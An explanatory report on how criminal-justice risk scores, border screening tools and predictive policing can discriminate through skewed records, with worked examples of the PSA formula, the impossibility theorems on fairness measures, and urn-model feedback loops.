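# Biased risk scores and screening systems in criminal justice and border control: how skewed data leads to discrimination, and how audits look for it

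## How risk scores and screening systems work, and where bias enters

Courts, police forces, probation services and immigration authorities use software to score people, sort applications and match faces. The results affect who waits for trial in jail, who gets a visa and whom border guards take aside. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as be rearrested or overstay a visa. A triage tool sorts cases into lighter or heavier scrutiny without formally deciding them. An official usually still makes the decision, and an override is when that official departs from the system's recommendation.

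Critics who say such systems treat some groups worse than others can mean different things. The records behind a score may be skewed. Officials may have written a rule, without using statistics, that puts one group at a disadvantage. Or the score may be sound, but judges and caseworkers act on it more harshly for some people than for others. These problems need different remedies. Better data, for example, will not fix a rule that officials wrote themselves.

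### Where officials use them

*An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) describes risk assessment as the most mature and widely deployed use of algorithms in American criminal justice. Police forces forecast where crime will happen and also assess individuals. One example in the European Commission's guidance, the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, is software that rates the danger in a domestic violence case from victim statements, police reports and restraining orders. A judge setting bail may see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score for the period before trial. COMPAS, a commercial tool, can influence sentencing and placement in prison, while the older LSI-R typically guides treatment. Federal prisons score inmates with PATTERN, and the score affects whether they can earn a shorter sentence. Probation services predict who will break the conditions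 of supervision, and Pennsylvania's parole board has used a machine-learning model.

That last case is unusual. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts, found no other working example of advanced machine learning in crime risk assessment. Most of the tools are simple statistical formulas, some with roots in the 1990s.

Border screening starts with the application. Canada uses AI to triage visa and asylum cases so that simple ones move quickly and officers can focus on the rest, according to the law firm Fragomen. Britain's Electronic Travel Authorisation, a permit for visitors who need no visa, uses largely automated first checks of identity, criminal record and basic eligibility. A caseworker reviews the refusals, according to the International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system*. The European Union's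 equivalent, ETIAS, is not yet running. Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026) reported the postponement in August.

Guards at border crossings may use entry-check scores and live face recognition. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* includes both among its examples of high-risk systems, along with a system that ranks visa applicants by predicted overstay risk using nationality and similar variables. These examples illustrate a legal category and are not a list of systems in use. The AI Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Britain's Home Office has signed a contract for software that estimates a migrant's age from their face. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* explains that a child whom officials wrongly class as an adult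 can end up sharing a bedroom with adult strangers, and becomes liable to detention and forced removal. Honkonen's *Artificial intelligence and migration* (2025) proposes a draft resolution for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly that would bar authorities from justifying detention with predictions that a person will abscond.

### Building a score step by step

The PSA makes a good worked case because its developers publish the whole formula.

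Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the tool, started with 1.5 million past cases from nearly 300 American jurisdictions. These are the training data, the past records from which a model's weights or rules are derived. Only about half were usable, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*. In the others, the data were incomplete or the defendant had stayed in jail. Nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have been rearrested if released. This problem is called selective labels, because the outcome is visible only for some people, here those whom a judge chose to release.

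The next component is the recorded outcome, the event in the data that the score is built to predict. The PSA predicts three outcomes. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* defines one of them, "new criminal arrest", as an arrest during pretrial release, including arrest by citation or summons. A judge presumably cares about reoffending, but this outcome records police activity, not crimes or convictions.

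The developers then chose variables and gave each a weight. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that the score is easy to add up. (Other tools skip the weighting. Hamilton, in *How Risk Scores Are Built*, notes that some instruments count every item equally, which is simpler and often somewhat less accurate.) For new criminal arrest, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives these points:

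| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court hearing in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

For example, a 21-year-old could get 7 points: 2 for age, 3 for a pending charge, 1 for a misdemeanor conviction and 1 for a recently missed hearing. A conversion table turns 7 or 8 points into a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. At 23, the same person would have 5 points and a score of 4. Without the pending charge, the 21-year-old would have 4 points and a score of 3.

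Each jurisdiction writes a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release. The judge receives a report with the scores, the answers behind them and the suggested conditions, but can make any decision the law allows. The procedure therefore contains all three possible sources of unfairness: the arrest records that shape the points, the matrix that local officials write, and the judge's interpretation of the report.

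Many tools produce a probability instead of points, and then somebody must choose a threshold, such as a 20% or 45% chance of rearrest, above which a person counts as high risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this as a normative choice. That seems right, because data cannot settle how many people a court should detain unnecessarily to prevent one further offence.

A hand-written rule, by contrast, uses no training data or estimated weights. An official might instruct the software to refer every applicant of a certain nationality and age for extra checks, and any bias lies in the choice of criteria. In practice, systems mix the two approaches. The AI Act Service Desk describes a set-up in which one module calculates overstay rates by route and season, and an ordinary rule engine applies those rates to named travellers. The combination counts as high-risk, although neither module would on its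 own.

Face matching compares images rather than predicting conduct. The software turns each image into a string of numbers, measures how similar two strings are, and reports a match if the similarity is above a set threshold. Verification checks one person against one claimed identity, as at a passport gate. Identification searches for a face among many, and the AI Act treats remote identification separately from verification, as the legal text in Statewatch's *Annex I* shows. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, while the correct answer in rearrest prediction is disputed.

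### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Every yes-or-no prediction can turn out in four ways. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people and a tool has marked some of them as high risk (the numbers are invented):

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged high risk | 180 | 140 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 560 | 680 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the recorded outcome, here 300 of 1,000 people, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the recorded outcome whom the tool flagged as high risk (140 of 700, or 20%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the recorded outcome whom the tool did not flag (120 of 300, or 40%). Lowering the threshold would flag more people, which would reduce false negatives and increase false positives.

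Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a tool predicts. This tool is right about 740 people in 1,000, but a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 700. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly picked person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly picked person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In one systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six American pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. These tools clearly predict better than chance, but any threshold would still misclassify many people.

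A risk score is calibrated if people with the same score have the predicted outcome equally often, whatever their group. If 35% of white defendants with a score of 4 are rearrested, then about 35% of black defendants with a score of 4 should be too. "Calibration" is also used more loosely to mean that a predicted 10% risk comes true about 10% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note with some regret that few validation studies report calibration in this second sense.

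### How records become skewed

Label bias is error in the recorded outcome that is larger for one group than for another. Suppose two people sell drugs, one on a street that police patrol every night and one in a quiet suburb. If only the first is rearrested, only the first is recorded as a reoffender. The size of this distortion across a whole country is difficult to establish because, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) points out, reliable figures exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. Label bias can also sustain itself through a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions produce the records that later justify the same decisions. If a system sends police where past arrests cluster, they make more arrests there, and those arrests confirm the system's forecast.

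Unrepresentative samples are a separate problem. A face-matching model trained mostly on light-skinned faces may make more mistakes on dark-skinned ones, even if every training photograph is labeled with the right name.

Accurate records can also pass on discrimination. If a prejudiced judge jails one person and fines another for the same theft, the jail sentence adds 2 points under the PSA at the first person's next arrest, which is enough to move someone from a 4 to a 5. Correcting clerical errors would not remove those points, because the record of the jail sentence is accurate.

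Bias can also enter through proxies, which are variables that stand in for others, as a neighbourhood can stand in for ethnicity. Another source is data from a different population or period. Overstay records from before a change in visa rules may be of little use in assessing today's applicants, and a formula built on data from 300 jurisdictions may predict poorly in another. For this reason, PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) retested the PSA on 4,570 cases from a single county in South Dakota, with separate analyses by race and gender.

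Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared sources of bias in experiments on seven datasets, including the COMPAS records. They altered the training data by removing some or all members of the disadvantaged group, switching some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable (label bias), and making proxies stronger or weaker. They then measured how the resulting models treated each group in unaltered test data. Underrepresentation did less harm than the field usually assumes, while label bias combined with proxies did far more.

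False bad outcomes in a group's records do more harm when another variable, such as neighbourhood or age bracket, reveals who belongs to the group, because the model can then assign the extra risk to that group. Without such a variable, the false outcomes slightly raise everyone's estimated risk. The unaltered COMPAS test records still contain any bias introduced by policing, so they are an imperfect benchmark. None of the seven datasets involves face matching, where small samples could well matter more.

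### Why deleting race is not enough

According to the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the PSA "does not rely on factors such as race, ethnicity, or geography". None of these is an input, but the remaining inputs can act as proxies for race. Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants, so they will more often receive the 2 points for being 22 or younger. Pending charges and past jail terms depend on earlier decisions by police and judges. Several variables can together identify a group quite well, even though each may be only weakly related to it. Ceccon and colleagues measure this by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the other variables. The more accurate its predictions, the stronger the proxies.

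A developer who also deletes the proxies, removing everything correlated with race, may have little left to predict with, because age and criminal history provide most of the score's predictive power. Deleting data can also do harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that a tool that ignores gender may overstate women's risk, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records. An agency that keeps no data on race cannot check whether its tool treats racial groups differently.

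### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race. A rule that adds points for being black would be a clear example. Indirect discrimination is the use of a rule that looks neutral but burdens one group more without sufficient justification, and it is close to disparate impact in American law. For example, adding points for a pending charge looks neutral, but it burdens one group more if police charge that group more readily. The legal question is then whether the gain in prediction justifies the burden.

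Legitimate criteria are harder to separate from discriminatory ones in border control, because visa law openly distinguishes between nationalities and nationality is also an effective proxy for ethnicity. Honkonen's draft resolution would therefore prohibit risk profiling by nationality or ethnicity. Many governments would presumably resist this, since nationality is among the first things a visa officer looks at.

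### What scale changes

A badly chosen weight in a risk score harms people everywhere the score is used, while a prejudiced judge harms only the people who come before that judge. The weight also skews scores in the same direction each time, so the errors don't cancel out. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA*, four American states use the PSA statewide and many counties also use it, with adoptions as recent as 2026. If the PSA's age cut-off at 22 is a mistake, it affects defendants in both Arizona and New Jersey.

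Uniformity also makes the mistake easier to find, because anyone with the records can recalculate a score for last year's defendants, which is impossible with a judge's intuition. Fairness audits depend on such records. They are structured examinations of whether a system treats groups differently and whether the difference can be justified. *Public safety assessment* (2020) used 164,597 cases from Kentucky and found that the PSA's predictive accuracy was roughly at the level the field generally accepts, but that the relationship between the score for missing court and defendants' actual behaviour differed by race. The paper concluded that this difference did not amount to disparate impact, and called for more local studies.

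Auditing a risk score requires access to information about how it works. Outsiders can check the arithmetic of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) using a published table. The company that sells COMPAS releases only limited documentation, so researchers have had to reconstruct the method from its results.

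## Why common measures of fairness conflict

There are several ways to use a tool's scores and later arrest records to compare how it treats two groups. In the dispute over COMPAS, journalists showed that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants far more often than white ones, and its developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both. Both calculations were correct. Soon afterwards, two papers proved that no tool can pass both tests when the groups have different base rates, unless it predicts perfectly.

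### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no flag

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, compared two fairness standards for tools that either flag a person as high risk or do not. Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the recorded outcome, to be the same in each group. Error rate balance requires the groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. If base rates differ between groups, a tool with predictive parity cannot also have error rate balance.

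To see why, take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who have the outcome is pN. If FNR is the false negative rate, the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

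FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is only bookkeeping, so it holds for any tool. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates can differ only through p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome. Here is an invented example with a PPV of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
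| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 150 | 90 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Chouldechova calculates how such gaps affect penalties. If a flag added 100 days in jail, people with no later arrest would serve an average of 30 extra days in group A and about 13 in group B.

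A court could close the gap in false positive rates only by creating a gap in another measure. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 12.9% with the PPV still at 70%, the tool would have to miss 70% of the group's rearrested people instead of 30%. Alternatively, the court could flag more people in group B until its false positive rate reached 30%, but then only half of the flags in that group would be correct. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off in the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, where the recorded base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Equalising false positive rates at the same PPV would have raised the false negative rate for black defendants to around 70%.

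The equation also shows the exceptions. If p is the same in both groups, all the other terms can be equal. If every flag is correct, both false positive rates are zero regardless of the base rates.

Predictive parity is similar to calibration, but a calibrated score can fail it. If flagged people in group A mostly score 10 and those in group B mostly score 7, flags will be correct more often in group A, even though each score indicates the same risk in both groups.

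### The same conflict in scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: a score of 0.4 means a 40% chance of the outcome in either group, and so on.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
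- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

For scores, the two balance conditions are the equivalents of equal false positive and false negative rates. By the theorem, a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof starts from calibration, which implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. So if p is the group's base rate, and people without the outcome score x on average and people with it score y, then (1 − p)x + py = p. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With the base rates from the table, group A gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and group B gives 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical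 and the conflict disappears. Giving everyone the base rate as their score then satisfies all three conditions, but it doesn't help a judge distinguish between people.

The proof applies to a judge's private estimates as well as to software, and it holds whether or not the tool uses race as an input. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. Unless the test is perfect, it must fail at least one of the three conditions.

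Researchers have since found more conflicts. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration, and extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to any finite list of them. It also finds that the gap in base rates determines how much predictive information is lost for each gain in fairness.

### Whom each measure protects

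Equal false positive rates protect people who would not be rearrested. If the rates differ, some of these people are more likely to be detained because of their group, even though they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores", as Kleinberg and colleagues write.

False negative rates are equal when, among people who are later rearrested, the tool rated the same share of each group as low risk. If the rates differ, one group more often gets leniency that turns out to be a mistake. Potential victims also have a stake, but they need the rates to be low, and equal rates can both be very high.

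Calibration and predictive parity mainly serve the official who reads the score. If a score of 7 meant a 40% risk for one racial group and a 60% risk for another, a judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

A further measure, statistical parity, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. It protects the group as a whole from a disproportionate burden, but it also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. American employment law has a rough version, the four-fifths rule. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. In the worked example, 50% of group A and 70% of group B are not flagged. The ratio is 71%, so the tool would fail. Chouldechova thinks statistical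 parity suits hiring and admissions but is hard to justify when predicting reoffending.

### The case for one threshold

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) considers a court that wants to prevent violent crime but treats every detention as a harm. The court does best by detaining everyone whose risk exceeds a certain level, whatever their race. The paper proves that if the court must also equalise false positive rates or detention rates across racial groups, the best rule generally needs a different threshold for each group. The court would then release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test, to such a policy.

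The paper compares rules that would each detain 30% of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida. It estimates that requiring equal false positive rates, instead of using a single threshold, would raise violent crime by released defendants by 7%, and that 14% of the people detained would be people the single threshold would release. For equal detention rates, the estimates are 9% and 17%. But the single threshold detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

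Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that equalising error rates can hurt both groups. They suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a detention threshold of 25% risk. Equal false positive rates would then require thresholds of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, evidently by mistake, since it then says that white defendants face the stricter rule.) Courts would jail some white defendants whose risk is below 25%. If people mostly commit violence within their own communities, black communities would bear most of the harm from the more lenient threshold.

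They also warn that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so a gap in error rates does not show whether a court applied different standards. Suppose everyone in group C has a 20% risk of a later arrest, while in group D half the people have a 10% risk and half have a 30% risk. Both groups have a base rate of 20%. If a court has accurate risk estimates and detains everyone above 25%, it will detain nobody in group C and half of group D. Of 1,000 people in group D, 800 would have no later arrest, and the court would detain 350 of them, a false positive rate of 44%. The rate in group C is zero, even though the threshold and the base rates are the same for both groups.

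Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Discrimination concerns where the threshold lies, but a false positive rate averages over everyone above it. A related test compares how often decisions about each group prove successful. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) applied this test to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make its results misleading in practice.

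A group's false positive rate can improve when its situation gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin bringing minor drug charges, mostly against black people who pose little risk of violence. If 500 such people are added to group A in the table, and the tool flags none of them and the police rearrest none, the group's false positive rate falls from 30% to 15%. The 150 people wrongly flagged are no better off, and 500 more people face criminal charges.

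Calibration also has a weakness, which the same researchers acknowledge. The people in group C may look alike only because the developer ignored their criminal records. A score of 20% for all of them would still be calibrated, but the riskiest among them would all go free. An auditor cannot detect this from scores and outcomes alone, and has to look at how the developer built the tool.

### The case for equal error rates

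The argument for one threshold assumes that detention does the same harm whoever the defendant is. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that this may be false. Detaining a sole caregiver harms her children too, and detention may do more social damage in some communities than in others. Either could justify different thresholds.

Chouldechova puts more weight on who is harmed by the errors. If a flag brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that people who do not reoffend are punished more harshly more often in one group than in another. Equalising only one of the two error rates may shift the disparity onto other people. In at least some cases, she would therefore equalise both and give up predictive parity, using a different cut-off for each group if necessary. Her argument does not apply to tools such as the federal courts' Post Conviction Risk Assessment, where a high score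 is meant to bring help.

Another argument for equalising error rates, from Hardt, Price and Srebro, is that it gives developers a reason to collect better data on the group that suffers more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that poor data need not be the cause of unequal error rates. In their Broward County model, predictions were slightly more accurate for black defendants than for white ones (an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75), even though black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. They could even equalise the false positive rates by discarding information about black defendants until the predictions for them were barely better than chance.

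Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute the claim that fairness constraints reduce accuracy. Researchers measure accuracy against arrest records, and if those records are biased, a constraint that seems to reduce accuracy may correct an error. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already partly addressed this problem by counting only arrests for violent crime, which they consider less prone to bias than arrests for minor offences.

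Corbett-Davies and Goel seem right on the narrower point that a gap in false positive rates does not by itself show that a tool is biased. The gap does show who is harmed more often by the tool's mistaken flags, and a single threshold does not help them. Some remedies avoid the choice between fairness measures. A court could raise the threshold for everyone, or respond to a flag with supervision in the community instead of jail, so that a false positive does less harm.

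### How much room there is for compromise

The theorems assume that the recorded outcome is correct. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. Label bias can make the recorded gap in base rates wider or narrower than the real one. The proofs would also apply to true reoffending, if anyone could measure it.

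The theorems are also strongest when fairness means exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But with a tolerance of 5%, their formula allows the base rates to differ by up to about 32 percentage points.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of positive predictive value and error rates that are arithmetically possible for two groups. They found that many combinations remain possible if each measure may differ between the groups by up to 5 percentage points and the base rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

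In the worked example, such a compromise still leaves a gap of about 11 points between the false positive rates if the PPV is kept around 70% and the false negative rate around 30%, with a 5-point tolerance on each. The gap falls below 5 points if the court flags about half as many people, but the court then misses roughly two-thirds of the people the police later rearrest. Flagging fewer people would usually also raise the PPV, which would help narrow the gap.

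Recent work tends to suggest that the conflict is often milder in practice than in theory. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which many models came close to satisfying supposedly incompatible measures. However, some apparent solutions leave disparities in place. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that Sariola and colleagues (2026) resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then indicated parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study.

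It is unclear how far the optimism extends to criminal justice. Bell and colleagues' five datasets cover subjects such as school exams, loans and diabetes. They also selected people with the outcomes already known, which shows that a fair selection exists but not that a model could find it in advance. Rare outcomes made their constraints harder to meet. For one Ukrainian exam, with base rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys, they found no selection that met them. Violent rearrest is also fairly rare, at 12% for white defendants and 21% for black defendants in the Broward County data.

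## Models and simulations of biased police records

Most crimes enter police records only if a victim reports them or an officer sees them. Researchers can calculate or simulate how the resulting gaps would affect a risk score or a patrol map. There is less evidence on what happens once police use the software, and the results are more mixed.

### Label bias in numbers

Suppose courts release 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and 40% of each group commit one new offence. An offence leads to arrest half the time in one neighbourhood, which police patrol lightly, and three quarters of the time in the other, which they patrol heavily.

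| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Rearrested | 200 | 300 |
| Recorded base rate | 20% | 30% |
| Not rearrested | 800 | 700 |
| Of these, reoffended unnoticed | 200 | 100 |

A model that is perfectly calibrated to these arrests will rate people from the heavily policed neighbourhood 1.5 times as risky, although both groups reoffend equally often. An auditor who compares the scores with arrests will find nothing wrong, because the test data contain the same error as the training data.

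Error rates become unreliable too. In the lightly policed neighbourhood, a quarter of the people who were not rearrested did reoffend, compared with a seventh in the other. Some of the tool's apparent false positives are therefore correct predictions, and the share that are correct can differ between the groups.

If the chances of arrest were known, dividing the recorded rates by them would correct the bias. For example, 20% divided by 0.5 and 30% divided by 0.75 both give 40%. But these chances are usually unknown, and for the COMPAS data researchers can only estimate them indirectly. Predicting convictions instead of arrests would not avoid the problem, since a conviction normally starts with an arrest. In *Contagious Discrimination*, Lu and Mungan (2026) develop a theory of how biased policing can interact with charging and sentencing even when courtroom rules are race-blind.

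### Selective labels at a bail hearing

In a hypothetical example, 100 defendants have identical records, which show that each is 21 and has a charge pending. In court, the judge learns that 40 of them have a parent or employer who will supervise them. The judge releases those 40 and jails the other 60. Police later rearrest 4 of the 40, so the recorded rearrest rate for defendants of this kind is 10%.

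Suppose half of the 60 jailed defendants would have been rearrested if released. The true rate for the whole group would be 34%, but the records can't include those 30 rearrests because the defendants were in jail. A model trained only on the released defendants would estimate everyone's risk at 10%. A court that relied on this estimate and released all 100 defendants would expect 10 rearrests but see 34.

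If judges hold black defendants to a stricter standard, the black defendants they release will be unusually low-risk, and a model trained on them may underestimate the risk of black defendants in general. Label bias from heavy policing raises their scores instead. The two errors might partly cancel out, but we can't tell from the records alone whether they do.

Differences between judges offer a partial remedy. If a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge will release some defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed, and researchers can see how they behave. Researchers still have no such data on defendants whom every judge would jail.

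### A feedback loop in an urn

Selective labels turn into a feedback loop when a model's own output determines which outcomes become visible. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent this with an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds a ball for each crime on record, coloured by area. Each day a ball drawn at random determines where the officer goes. The ball then goes back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it. One possible run, starting from one ball for each area, is:

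| Day | Chance of going to A | Officer goes to | Finds a crime? | Balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | Yes | 2 A, 1 B |
| 2 | 67% | A | Yes | 3 A, 1 B |
| 3 | 75% | B | No | 3 A, 1 B |
| 4 | 75% | A | Yes | 4 A, 1 B |

On day 5, the chance of a patrol in area A is 80%. Area B may have had just as much crime on days 1, 2 and 4, but no officer was there to record it.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, each area's long-run share of patrols is random and follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball each, every split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one of the two areas ends up with more than 90% of patrols. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, perhaps because police used to patrol A more, A's share will probably settle within about ten points of 60%, because new records do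 not correct the old imbalance.

If the rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate eventually gets nearly all the visits. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, a visit to A uncovers crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. Sending patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4% of visits. Instead, B's share tends to 100%, because each extra B ball makes another visit to B more likely and nothing offsets this.

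That theorem describes the infinitely long run, and with rates this close, the drift is extremely slow. If both areas start with equally long records, then under the same rules B's record must grow roughly 30-billion-fold before B gets 90% of patrols. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues ran 1,000-day simulations with estimated drug-crime rates for two areas of Oakland, California (3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day), and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each round. The simulations converged on sending every patrol to the area with the higher rate, although a split proportional to the crime rates would have sent only 56.7% there.

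Their correction discards some records. When an officer finds a crime, a second ball is drawn from the urn, and the crime is recorded by adding a new ball only if the second ball has the other colour. Suppose A gets 90% of patrols and the crime rates are equal. Of every 100 crimes officers find, 90 will be in A and 10 in B. The second draw discards 90% of A's and 10% of B's, which leaves 9 from each. The urn then converges on the true ratio of crime rates. An agency could also keep every record but give it less weight the more often police visit the area, as survey statisticians do with groups they have sampled more heavily.

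Crime reports from the public weaken the loop, because residents can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports have half the weight and residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, the paper's formula gives area B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. But in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program for forecasting crime, the predictions still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported incidents. Filtering the program's inputs brought the predictions back to around the right ratio, although they remained noisy.

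Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail if a smaller share of crime is reported in some areas than in others. The urn model also leaves out deterrence, since its patrols can only add crimes to the record, while real patrols may prevent some. The same mechanism could arise outside policing, such as in visa decisions if past refusals count against later applicants from the same country.

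### Simulated patrols in Oakland and Baltimore

PredPol divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and borrows its mathematics from models of earthquake aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in a box at time t is

μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the box's background rate and the sum runs over past crimes there, at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the prediction by an amount that depends on θ and fades at a speed set by ω. The program uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, and police patrol the boxes with the highest predictions.

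In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested the published algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records. They chose drug crime because drug use can be estimated without police records. They estimated the number of drug users in each part of the city by combining a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

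Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and noted which places it would have flagged for patrols. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. For people of other races, the rate was 1.5 times that of white residents. This gap comes from the historical records, before any feedback. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. With these extra crimes in the data, the algorithm predicted an ever-widening gap in crime between the targeted places and the rest.

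The 20% figure is an assumption. The comparison with drug use also assumes that people use drugs near home and that national survey patterns hold in Oakland. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum defends the assumption that people use drugs near home by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that research finds most drug use happens indoors. The feedback result does not depend on either assumption about drug use.

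A newer simulation had less clear-cut results. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) used records from Baltimore to compare a PredPol-type model with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. The study simulated 300 days under eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and data sources. An officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and in half of the combinations residents reported 40% of crimes.

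Both methods produced feedback loops. The PredPol-type model was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five, but its bias generally grew faster, so a longer simulation might have reversed the ranking. When Semsar and colleagues used all crime types, the loop tended to send extra police to white neighbourhoods. Their simulation treats Baltimore's crime records as complete and accurate, so it cannot detect any bias already in them. A city that drops prediction software may go back to crime maps, which can create a similar feedback loop.

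### The company's reply and the Los Angeles trial

PredPol objected that the Oakland study tested drug-crime prediction, which the company does not sell. Its spokesman MacDonald told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that PredPol does not predict drug crimes because "these can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". PredPol thereby concedes Lum and Isaac's point about drug records, but its objection is a good reason not to extend their figures to burglary or car theft, which victims usually report.

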